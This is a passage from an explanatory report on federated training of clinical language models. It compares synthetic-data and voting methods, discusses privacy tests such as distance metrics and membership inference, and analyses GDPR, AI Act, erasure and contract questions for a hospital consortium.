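3. The server trains a new model on the generated images for all clients.

The methods differ mainly in the signal clients send to the server. In OSCAR, from *One-Shot Federated Learning with Classifier-Free Diffusion Models* (2025), clients describe their images in words and send an encoded description for each class. In FedDEO, clients run the diffusion model themselves and adjust an encoded description until it fits their images. In FedLMG, from *One-Shot Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Local Model-Guided Diffusion Models* (2023), clients train ordinary image classifiers, which then guide the server's diffusion model towards images they would classify correctly. FedDISC requires no training by clients, but its server needs labelled images to help clients guess the classes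 of their own images.

Tong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning*, propose a simpler signal. In their method, FedDoG, a client runs its images through a public image encoder and sends only the average of the resulting embeddings, plus a number for how similar they are. They compared the methods on DomainNet, with six clients that each had a different kind of picture, such as photos, paintings or quick doodles. The server trained a small classifier on the generated pictures and tested it on real ones:

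| Method | Numbers each client sends | Computing per client | Doodles | Photos | All six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | none | none | 6.5% | 84.5% | 46.7% |
| FedDEO | 1.18 million | 2,573 s | 5.4% | 83.9% | 45.9% |
| FedLMG | 11.2 million | 26 s | 9.3% | 86.7% | 51.3% |
| FedDoG | about 1,000 | 1.9 s | 33.4% | 80.7% | 58.1% |

In the first row, the server gave the generator only the class names, so it used no private data. FedDEO did no better, although it took 43 minutes of computing per client. FedDoG helped a lot with doodles but made the classifier worse at photos, which the generator could already imitate well. DENSE, which combines locally trained classifiers without a public generator, reached 54.7% overall, more than both FedDEO and FedLMG.

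A hospital with an unusual type of scan has the same problem as the client with the doodles. Tong and colleagues suggest using an encoder trained on medical images, but a better encoder wouldn't enable the generator to produce a kind of image that was missing from its training data.

The study didn't include ordinary federated training over many rounds or training on the pooled real images, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a single exchange. It also covered only methods that train classifiers, which are easier to train than generative models.

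FedDoG has no DP guarantee, although averaging makes it much harder to identify individual images. Tong and colleagues tested an attack in which the server tries to tell which images contributed to an average. It scored between 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more accurate version of FedDoG sends a separate average for each class, and there the attack scored 0.76 when clients had two images per class and 0.54 when they had 32. A hospital with only two scans of a rare disease would therefore expose those patients the most.

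### A private generator at each site

A site can get a formal privacy guarantee by fine-tuning a public language model on its records with DP-SGD, using the model to generate new records and sending only those. The site doesn't have to trust the server, because the guarantee covers everything the site sends.

However, each site has only its own records to train on, so the noise does more damage. In their survey, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this kind of fine-tuning for more than 10,000 examples and advise against it for fewer than 5,000. Ten hospitals with 3,000 notes each would all be below the lower limit, although they have 30,000 together. Ponomareva and colleagues also expect poor quality at an epsilon below 1 and consider values up to 10 reasonable, preferably with tests for leaks.

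Ponomareva and colleagues consider it better to train one generator across all the sites, using federated learning with DP, and then sample from it. Training that generator still requires exchanging model updates, so the synthetic data would save exchanges only for models the federation trains later.

Long documents are another problem. Most studies have generated texts of at most a few hundred tokens, and a discharge summary can easily be longer. Texts generated with DP also tend to be shorter than the real ones.

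Synthetic data also doesn't make it easier to hide a whole hospital, because a children's hospital's synthetic notes would have to look almost the same as a cancer center's.

*DP-RFT* (2026) keeps the private records out of the generator's training data. The generator's texts receive a noisy score for how well they match those records, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more likely.

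### Voting on a public model's texts

In Private Evolution, which researchers first developed for images, a public model produces candidates and the private records vote for the most similar ones. The sites never train a model. Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *PrE-Text*, adapted it to text in a federation:

1. The server gathers about 2,000 public texts as candidates and sends their embeddings to the clients.
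2. Each client finds the nearest candidate to each of its private texts and gives that candidate one vote.
3. The clients add noise to their vote counts, and secure aggregation adds up the counts.
4. The server subtracts a fixed threshold from every total and drops candidates that have no votes left. It draws the next candidates in proportion to the remaining votes and changes some of their words.
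5. After 11 rounds, a larger public model, LLaMA-2-7B, writes two million texts similar to the survivors, and the server trains the final model on them.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, also train the generator. In their method, POPri, LLaMA-3-8B writes ten texts for each of 1,800 prompts. Clients score every text by its average similarity to their own texts and send noisy scores to the server. For each prompt, the server takes the texts ranked first and fifth and trains the generator to prefer the first. Pairing the first with the fifth worked better than pairing it with the last, which was often too different from the clients' texts to be informative.

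Both studies used the synthetic texts to train DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters that fits on a phone. The guarantee covered all of a client's texts. These are the shares of next tokens that the model predicted correctly, with an epsilon of 1.29 in the first two columns and 1 in the last two:

| Training data | Job texts | Coding questions | Biology abstracts | Political speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
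| Public data only | 70.2% | 63.3% | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| Federated training with DP | 70.3% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Private Evolution | 71.8% | 65.0% | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | – | – | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Private data without DP | 73.0% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 74.5% |

Synthetic data beat federated training on all four datasets, but not all of the gain came from the clients' votes. For the first two columns, the public data included texts that LLaMA-2-7B had written without private input. On job texts, these alone did as well as federated training with DP. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using a large public model as a teacher, which the federated models didn't have. The POPri study doesn't control for this, because its public baseline is DistilGPT2 without further training.

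Raising epsilon from 1 to 7 hardly changed POPri's accuracy, probably because with tens of thousands of clients the noise was no longer the main limit on accuracy. Ten hospitals could use the same voting procedure only if the privacy guarantee covered single notes or patients instead of whole hospitals.

Voting can also help train models that are too large for the clients. LLaMA-2-7B correctly predicted 45.8% of the tokens in the job texts before fine-tuning and 52.2% after training on 50,000 texts from PrE-Text. Without privacy, it reached 52.6%. The experiment lacks a comparison with training on 50,000 texts written without the votes, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

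In one POPri round, a client needs 0.01 seconds of GPU time, compared with 4.8 seconds for FedAvg, but POPri's server needs almost four hours of GPU time.

The public model limits what voting can achieve. Hou, Wang and colleagues point out that if the model writes only English, clients who have only Spanish texts would have to vote for English texts that don't resemble theirs, and their votes could make the model even less useful to them. Ponomareva and colleagues also doubt that Private Evolution works well on subjects the public model hasn't seen, but they recommend it for sites with few records and for an epsilon below 1.

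### Exchanging answers to public questions

Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, have clients exchange answers instead of records. Their method, FedCoFiT, works like this:

1. Each client fine-tunes its own model on its own data and has it answer the same set of public prompts.
2. The server groups the answers to each prompt by meaning, using embeddings.
3. It takes the answer closest to the centre of the largest group and sends it to all clients.
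4. The clients continue training on their own data and the chosen answers, and the process repeats.

With ten clients, 500 public prompts and LLaMA-7B, FedCoFiT scored 54.4 on an instruction-following test, compared with 50.4 for FedIT, 53.3 for FLoRA and 54.2 for a model trained on the pooled data. FedCoFiT's total traffic was 6 MB, while FedIT's was 3.13 GB. But even with FedIT, each client can transfer its share in about 25 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. The greater benefit for institutions is that each can use a different model, since the server needs only the answers.

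Abourayya and colleagues took the public prompts from the same dataset as the private training data. Performance fell when they used very few prompts or prompts in a very different chat format. Hospitals would therefore need public questions that resemble their clinical work. The comparison doesn't include clients that trained alone, so it doesn't show how much clients gained from one another's answers.

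Choosing the largest group can suppress expert knowledge. Suppose nine hospitals' models recommend the usual treatment for a set of symptoms, but the tenth hospital's model identifies a rare disease that needs a different treatment. The server sends the usual answer to every hospital, so the tenth also trains its model on that answer.

Answers can also contain text from a client's training data. Abourayya and colleagues prove that the answers are differentially private if each client trains with DP, and that the total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons from all rounds. The scores above are for the version without DP.

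### What Google does

Google has used synthetic text to train models for its Gboard phone keyboard. At first, its researchers prompted a public language model to write chat messages as a person of a given age and gender. They trained the keyboard model on these messages before federated training with DP. The messages were invented, so they revealed nothing about Gboard's users, but they weren't guaranteed to resemble what users type.

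According to Ponomareva and colleagues, Google researchers then trained a small language model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on users' data with DP. This model is used to select and give more weight to the synthetic messages that most resemble real ones. Developers can inspect the resulting data and use it in a data center to train models much larger than phones can handle. They test the finished models on live users.

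Google uses synthetic data as a supplement to federated training. The survey cites Google's finding that models trained on synthetic messages still did worse than models fine-tuned on real data with differential privacy. This seems to contradict the PrE-Text and POPri results, but Google can train on data from millions of phones, while PrE-Text had 1,250 simulated clients, and the noise added for privacy does much less harm with that many phones.

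### How a rare disease disappears

DP tends to remove rare cases from synthetic data first. Suppose ten hospitals have 10,000 patients with one note each and use Private Evolution for ten rounds, with an epsilon of 1 for each patient and a delta of $10^{-5}$. One round would need noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 on each vote count, and ten rounds would need $\sqrt{10}$ times as much, or about 15.

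Many candidates have no votes at all, so the server needs a threshold to keep noise from selecting them. If it drops every candidate with a noisy count below 30, these are the chances of surviving one round:

| Notes that vote for the candidate | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 74% |
| 100 | over 99.9% |

A disease with ten patients will usually disappear in the first round. A lower threshold would keep it more often but would also keep more candidates that match no patient. If no candidate mentions the disease, its ten notes count as votes for the nearest common disease, which then looks slightly more frequent than it is.

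The number of patients with the disease matters here, not their share. With 100,000 notes and the same proportion of cases, the disease would have 100 votes and the noise would be no larger. Joining a bigger federation can therefore keep a rare disease in the synthetic data, provided that the public model can describe it.

Some methods leave out rare cases on purpose. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that DP doesn't prevent a synthetic text from resembling one person's unusual text. Their method divides the space of embeddings into cells, keeps only the cells that contain many users' texts, and turns a noisy average from each one back into text. They prove that, with high probability, the results are not close to rare texts. This is useful for phone users who write about private matters, but it would defeat the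 purpose of a federation formed to study rare diseases.

Before training, each hospital can check for such losses by comparing how often each diagnosis appears in the synthetic notes and in its own notes, looking at rare diagnoses separately. If the hospitals publish these comparisons, epsilon must also account for them.

### Why distance tests don't prove privacy

Many people test the privacy of synthetic data by measuring the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one. A distance of zero means the generator has copied a record. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes one version in which the data passes if synthetic records are further from the training records than the training records are from each other.

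*ReMIA* (2026) describes a stricter version that uses real records kept out of training. For each training record, the tester checks whether the nearest synthetic record is closer than the nearest held-out record. If it is closer for significantly more than 50% of the training records, the synthetic data has probably leaked information about the training data. The 50% threshold assumes equal numbers of synthetic and held-out records, since a larger set is more likely to contain a close match.

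Even this version can miss serious leaks. Suppose a generator trained on 10,000 records copies 50 of them exactly and is otherwise perfect. The synthetic record is closer for all 50 copied records and for about half of the other 9,950, or 50.25% in total. Chance can easily move the result by half a percentage point, so the data passes the test even though it exposes 50 patients completely. A search for exact copies would find these, but not copies with a few changed details.

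The distance can also be large when a synthetic record identifies a real person. A synthetic patient might share a real patient's rare combination of job and diagnosis but have a different age, weight, blood pressure and address. These differences put the two records far apart, although a colleague could still recognise the patient. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found such a case in synthetic census-style data, where a few values identified people even though the synthetic records were far from the real ones. It also found no clear relation between distance and how well membership inference worked, even for diffusion models.

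It recommends using membership inference directly. In *ReMIA*'s setup for a standard attack, the tester generates 1,200 synthetic datasets, half from training data that includes a certain record and half from training data that doesn't. The tester trains the attack on 1,000 of these to detect whether the record was included, then measures its success on the other 200. This tests what an attacker would want to know, but only for one record at a time and for that particular attack.

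Repeating the fine-tuning 1,200 times is also far too slow for large models. If one run takes a day, all of them would take more than three years on one machine. A hospital can instead add many made-up canary records before a single training run and test whether the synthetic data reveals them. Canaries with rare diagnoses are especially useful because they test the kind of record most likely to stand out.

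## Who is responsible for a jointly trained model under the law?

Suppose five hospitals in five EU countries and a software company fine-tune an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters to read clinical notes. Each hospital trains a LoRA adapter on its own notes. The company runs the server that averages the adapters, and all six members receive the finished model. The EU has no separate law for federated learning, so the members mainly have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI models and systems.

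### Are the updates personal data?

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. The notes clearly fall under it, but it is less clear whether an adapter does, since it is only a list of numbers. In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) warn against assuming that updates are anonymous. They expect reconstructing training data from updates to be difficult and to work only for a fraction of the data, but they want the risk assessed in each case before the system starts.

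The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has drafted guidelines for assessing whether data are anonymous, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Data count as anonymous if the chance of identifying anyone is insignificant, though it needn't be zero. Since a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

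If the software company runs the server on the hospitals' behalf, it can't treat the updates as anonymous just because it can't reconstruct any notes itself. The test is whether the hospitals can identify patients. In one of the EDPB's examples, an agency that analyses customer records for a retailer has to treat them as personal data because the retailer can identify the customers. In another, a research institute receives patient records for its own independent project, so only its own ability to identify the patients matters.

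The hospitals could also forbid the company by contract to reconstruct any data. But the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore it. A contractual ban should only complement technical measures, so secure aggregation and prompt deletion of the updates would do more to support a claim of anonymity. The hospitals may also have to consider rogue employees and hackers, whom a contract wouldn't stop.

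The EDPB suggests testing whether information comes from one person's record by producing the data with and without that record. If someone can infer a patient's illness equally well from both versions, the inference rests on knowledge about people in general. Differential privacy limits the difference between the two versions when its privacy unit is a person. But the EDPB doesn't specify a value of epsilon for its test, so a consortium with a formal guarantee would still have to argue that its epsilon is low enough.

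### Is the finished model personal data?

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it by prompting the model, even by accident. This applies to every person in the training data, so a model that exposed one patient out of 10,000 would fail.

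However, not every correct output counts as exposure. In an example from the draft guidelines, someone infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't consider the employee whose salary was right to be identified. By this reasoning, an attack that produces thousands of guesses might not count if the attacker can't recognise the correct ones.

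The hospitals would have to document why they consider the model anonymous. The EDPB expects authorities to look at how developers selected and filtered the data, whether they used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood known attacks. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. A model for the hospitals' own staff may need less testing than one that anybody can download. If the documentation doesn't convince the authority, the authority can find that the hospitals have broken their duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

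If the model isn't anonymous, everyone who stores or uses it may be processing health data and would need a legal basis for doing so. Publishing the model could then amount to publishing patients' data.

The open base model may also contain personal data. If it does, the EDPB expects whoever deploys it to check whether its developer processed the data lawfully, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. If someone trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier violation shouldn't affect its later use under the GDPR. The hospitals therefore have a second reason to aim for anonymity, since it limits the damage if one member has trained unlawfully.

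These rules could still change. In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the European Commission proposed adding a test to the GDPR's definition of personal data that depends on who holds the data. A compromise text from May 2026 dropped this change, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026). The member states agreed on their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026). *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that the lawmaker drafting the European Parliament's position wants to keep it too. The October text is only a negotiating position, so the hospitals still have to follow the existing GDPR.

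### Who is the controller?

Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. If several organisations decide this together, they are joint controllers. A processor handles the data only on a controller's instructions.

The five hospitals choose the task, the base model and the training settings together, so they are probably joint controllers for the training, even though none of them can see the others' notes. In 2018, the Court of Justice ruled that a company with a Facebook page was jointly responsible for how Facebook processed the data of the page's visitors, although the company received only anonymous statistics. The EDPB cites this ruling to show that a joint controller doesn't need access to the data. Each hospital remains solely responsible for the records it keeps to treat its own patients.

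The software company is a processor as long as it only runs the server as instructed. If it also decides to use the hospitals' updates to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that purpose. The EDPB says the members should settle their roles before processing begins.

Joint controllers have to agree on who does what, for example who informs patients and who answers their requests, but a patient can send a request to any of them. A patient harmed by unlawful processing can also claim full compensation from any controller that bears some responsibility for it, and that controller can then recover the others' shares. A hospital therefore takes on some of the legal risk of four others whose data it can't inspect.

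### What legal basis does local training need?

A hospital that trains a model on its own computers is still processing personal data. As the EDPS and AEPD point out, decentralised training doesn't remove the need for a legal basis or reduce the amount of data each site trains on.

The hospital collected the notes to treat patients, so it has to show that it may also use them to train a model. Because these are health data, it needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of the GDPR's ten exceptions for sensitive data. Explicit consent from patients is only one of these exceptions, although CVDLINK, an EU-funded project on heart disease, claims in *Linking health data with trust* (2026) that the GDPR requires it. Other exceptions cover scientific research and public health, usually on the basis of national law, so the five hospitals may need five different justifications for the same training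 run.

The EDPB also adopted guidelines on scientific research in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, a research project can combine broad consent with separate consent to individual studies once their purposes are known. This would suit a consortium that doesn't yet know which models it will train next year. The software company would find it harder to rely on the research exception if its main goal was to sell the model.

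A private hospital or company might use legitimate interest as its ordinary legal basis. It then has to show that its interest is lawful and specific, that it needs the data, and that patients' interests don't outweigh its own. Federation can help because the EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. If federated training works about as well as pooling the notes, pooling becomes harder to justify. But the hospital or company still needs a separate exception to process sensitive data, and patients have a right to object.

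The Commission has proposed making this easier. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists a new article on legitimate interest in AI development and a new exception for sensitive data in AI. The member states' version of the AI provisions has met strong opposition, and the privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that it creates "massive loopholes for AI". The hospitals can't rely on either proposal until the EU adopts it.

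### What happens when a patient asks for erasure?

Suppose a patient of the third hospital asks it to erase her data after training has finished. National law may require the hospital to keep her medical file for some years, but the hospital can still remove her notes from the training set. The GDPR also lets it refuse the request if erasure would seriously impair research. If neither exception applies, what the hospital must do about the shared model depends on whether the model contains her personal data. If the model is anonymous, the hospital doesn't have to change it.

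According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning*, an advantage of federation is that only the local site is affected if a patient withdraws consent. This is true of the patient's notes, but the other members may hold a model trained on them. Withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, but that doesn't settle whether the members may keep using a model that still contains the patient's data.

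Removing the influence of certain data from a jointly trained model is called federated unlearning. If a patient asks five hospitals to remove her notes from a model they trained together, the surest method is to retrain from the base model without those notes, and all five hospitals have to take part. The GDPR normally gives them one month to act on a request, so they could collect requests and retrain once a month. If a run takes a day, each hospital would need 12 days of computing a year. They would also have to test each new model, which may take longer than the training.

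Subtracting the third hospital's updates would take less computation, but it doesn't undo their effect. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 1, and in each round hospitals A and B move it halfway towards their own optimum, 0 for A and 4 for B. Averaging their results gives 1.5 after one round and 1.75 after two. B's updates contributed 0.75 and 0.625, so subtracting them leaves 0.375. If A had trained alone, the parameter would be 0.25. The results differ because averaging halved A's updates, and A's second update started from a value that B's first update had changed.

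Unlearning is much easier when training takes a single round. The third hospital retrains its update without the patient's notes and sends the server the difference between the old update and the new one. The server scales this difference by the hospital's weight and adds it to the average, so the other hospitals don't have to do anything. But anyone who has both versions of the model can compare them, and the difference may reveal something about the patient who wanted their data erased.

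Other methods only approximate retraining. A hospital can train the model for a few steps to do worse on the patient's notes, then let all members train for a few more rounds to repair any damage. This is quick, but it may leave traces of the notes or make the model worse for similar patients. The hospital also has to keep the notes until it has finished.

It's hard to prove that unlearning has worked. Even if the model no longer completes the patient's notes, another prompt might still bring them out. The best comparison is with a model retrained without her notes, but anyone who had that model could use it instead. The parameters alone can't prove it either, because different training runs can lead to the same parameters. A convincing record would show which notes went into each run and who checked the logs.

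The consortium can prepare for erasure requests by saving the shared model after every round, so that it can restart from the last version trained without the patient's notes. This doesn't help if the hospital used them from the first round. The server should never need to store individual updates for this. Differential privacy for each patient also helps, because the model would have been almost the same without her data. That is a strong argument that there is nothing to erase, but no authority has said which epsilon would be enough.

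### When do the members become AI providers?

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, has to document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Someone who modifies the model can become a provider too, but under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modification has to use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

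The hospitals will stay far below the limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took $6 \times 8\cdot10^9 \times 1.5\cdot10^{13} = 7.2\cdot10^{23}$ operations, so the limit is a third of that, or $2.4\cdot10^{23}$. If each of the five hospitals makes three passes over 10,000 notes of 1,000 tokens, together they need about $7.2\cdot10^{18}$ operations, less than 1/30,000 of the limit. LoRA needs even fewer. If the hospitals don't know how much compute the original training took, the limit is a third of $10^{23}$, which is still thousands of times more than they use.

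A model can also become part of a high-risk AI system, which has much stricter rules. Computing power doesn't matter for this, only what people use the system for. CVDLINK writes that the AI Act classifies health-related AI systems as high-risk, but this is too broad. If the hospitals only use their model to find old notes for a research project, it's probably not high-risk. There are two main ways in which it could become so:

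- The model sorts emergency patients by urgency, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.
- The model is part of a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. This is usually the case for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The GDPR and the medical device rules still apply in the meantime. EU lawmakers have debated how far the AI Act should apply to medical devices, so the consortium should check the law again before planning for 2028.

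The provider of a high-risk system is whoever puts it on the market or into use under their own name. If the software company sells the model as a diagnostic tool, the company is the provider. If the consortium has no legal entity of its own, its members should name a provider before anyone uses the model on patients. A hospital can also become a provider without intending to, for example if it starts using a model meant for research notes to suggest diagnoses.

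Hospitals can build medical devices for their own patients under lighter rules, but they can't pass these devices on to another legal entity. A model that five hospitals and a company build together doesn't fit this exception well.

### How can they document data that nobody sees?

The provider of a high-risk system has to show that the training data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and that it has examined them for bias. In a federation, no one can look at all the data, which the EDPS and AEPD consider a weakness because nobody can compare records across sites or check the quality of the whole dataset.

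Several partial solutions exist, but all have drawbacks. The server can ask for statistics about each site's data. It can also add one site's update to the shared model and see whether the model improves, but an update from a children's hospital might not improve the model's score on mostly adult patients, even if the hospital's data are excellent. This test also requires the server to see each site's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Finally, the server can measure how far the parameters move in training, but large changes can mean either that a model is learning well or that its data are noisy.

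A better approach is for the hospitals to agree on one set of checks, which each runs on its own data. They could count notes by age group, sex, language and diagnosis, and withhold very small counts. They could also have a second specialist re-annotate 200 random notes at each site. If the specialist finds 10 notes labelled wrongly, the error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. That is precise enough to detect a hospital whose labels are much worse than the others'.

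They can measure bias in a similar way. Each hospital tests the shared model on its own held-out notes and reports how many answers were right for each group of patients. If five hospitals each have only 12 test patients with a rare disease, none of them could measure accuracy for this group well alone, but together they have 60. The hospitals should also compare their separate results. An outside auditor could visit each hospital and repeat the checks on a sample, so the provider wouldn't have to rely on the hospitals' own reports.

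### The European Health Data Space

Most of the European Health Data Space's rules on reusing health data will apply from March 2029. Researchers and companies will be able to request a permit to use health records from many institutions, including for training AI. They will have to work in a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data. Patients will be able to opt out of having their records reused.

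This could replace some federations, because a public body would arrange access to the data so members wouldn't have to negotiate it themselves. The question of whether a model is anonymous will remain, since the answer determines whether the model may leave the secure environment. Federated training could still connect several such environments.

Users with a permit also must not try to identify patients. *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of comments by EU member states, cites this rule as an example of a legal ban on re-identification. Such a ban can support a claim of anonymity better than a contract can, although the EDPB would still ask whether people obey it. The rule doesn't cover the five hospitals when they train on their own records without a permit.

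### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most hospitals and the companies that handle patient data for them. It has no specific rule for model updates. Health data fall outside its privacy rules if someone removes 18 kinds of identifier or an expert finds that the risk of identifying a patient is very small. An adapter may still reveal a patient even if the notes used to train it contain no names or dates, so a federation would do better to ask an expert to assess that risk. HIPAA gives patients no general right to erasure, though state laws may add duties.

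The UK has its own version of the GDPR, so the questions about controllers, legal basis and erasure are much the same. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists federated learning as a privacy-enhancing technology in its guidance. It also warns that updates can leak information and recommends combining federation with other safeguards.

### What the contract has to settle

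The law leaves much for the members to decide, so they need to agree on who owns the adapter and who may sell it, publish it or train it further. The base model's licence may limit these choices. In the drug companies' federation, the participants own the weights. Hospitals may prefer that the software company holds the weights and gives each hospital a permanent right to use them.

A hospital that leaves the federation can stop sending updates immediately, but the model will still contain what it learned from that hospital's data. The contract should state whether the remaining members may keep the model and who pays if they have to retrain it. If every departure required retraining, one member could threaten to leave to get its way. Letting the others keep the existing model would be more practical, unless the hospital leaves because its data were unlawful or wrong.

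The hospitals also need a right to inspect the server's code and logs, including proof that the company deletes updates on time. If updates leak, the members may have only 72 hours to notify the authorities, so the company must tell the hospitals well before that deadline. The EDPB adds that an incident can turn anonymous data back into personal data if its anonymity depended on keeping something secret. After such an incident, the members should test the model again.

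If a harmful update damages the model, secure aggregation may prevent the members from finding out who sent it. A contract clause that makes the sender pay would then be useless. The members could instead agree in advance to share such costs equally or take out joint insurance.

If the members use differential privacy, the contract should also specify the privacy unit. The GDPR protects people, so the unit should be a patient with all of that patient's notes. It doesn't protect facts about a hospital itself, so a hospital that wants to hide them needs a separate agreement. The members should also set a total epsilon for all future training on the same records.

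### A safeguard or an appearance of compliance?

The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) says in *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (2025) that federated learning strengthens data protection in sensitive sectors such as health. If five hospitals train a model together, someone who breaks into the server won't find their notes there. Each hospital also controls who sees its records and can stop taking part without asking anyone to return its data.

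But some supporters promise more. CVDLINK writes that model updates "carry no personal information", although it recommends adding noise to them to make records harder to reconstruct. Sherpa.ai headlined its article on the regulators' paper *EDPS Highlights Federated Learning as a Privacy Game-Changer*. The article mentions leaks and attacks, but the headline suggests an endorsement that the EDPS and AEPD didn't give. Hogan Lovells says another benefit is less exposure to the rules on international transfers, because only aggregated updates cross borders. But if the updates are personal data, sending them to a server outside the EU is still a transfer under the GDPR.

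The Canadian Digital Health Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* takes a more careful and accurate view, stating that "federated architecture alone cannot guarantee privacy". Researchers on the platform need approval from every hospital whose data they want to use. Federation is a good reason to consider a project safer than one that pools the same records, but it doesn't provide a legal basis or make the model anonymous.

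The hospitals should describe it that way to their patients too. They can truthfully say that the notes stay in the hospital, but should add that other members receive a model trained on those notes. The EDPB warns controllers not to use words like "anonymous" or "de-identified" if someone could still identify the people concerned.
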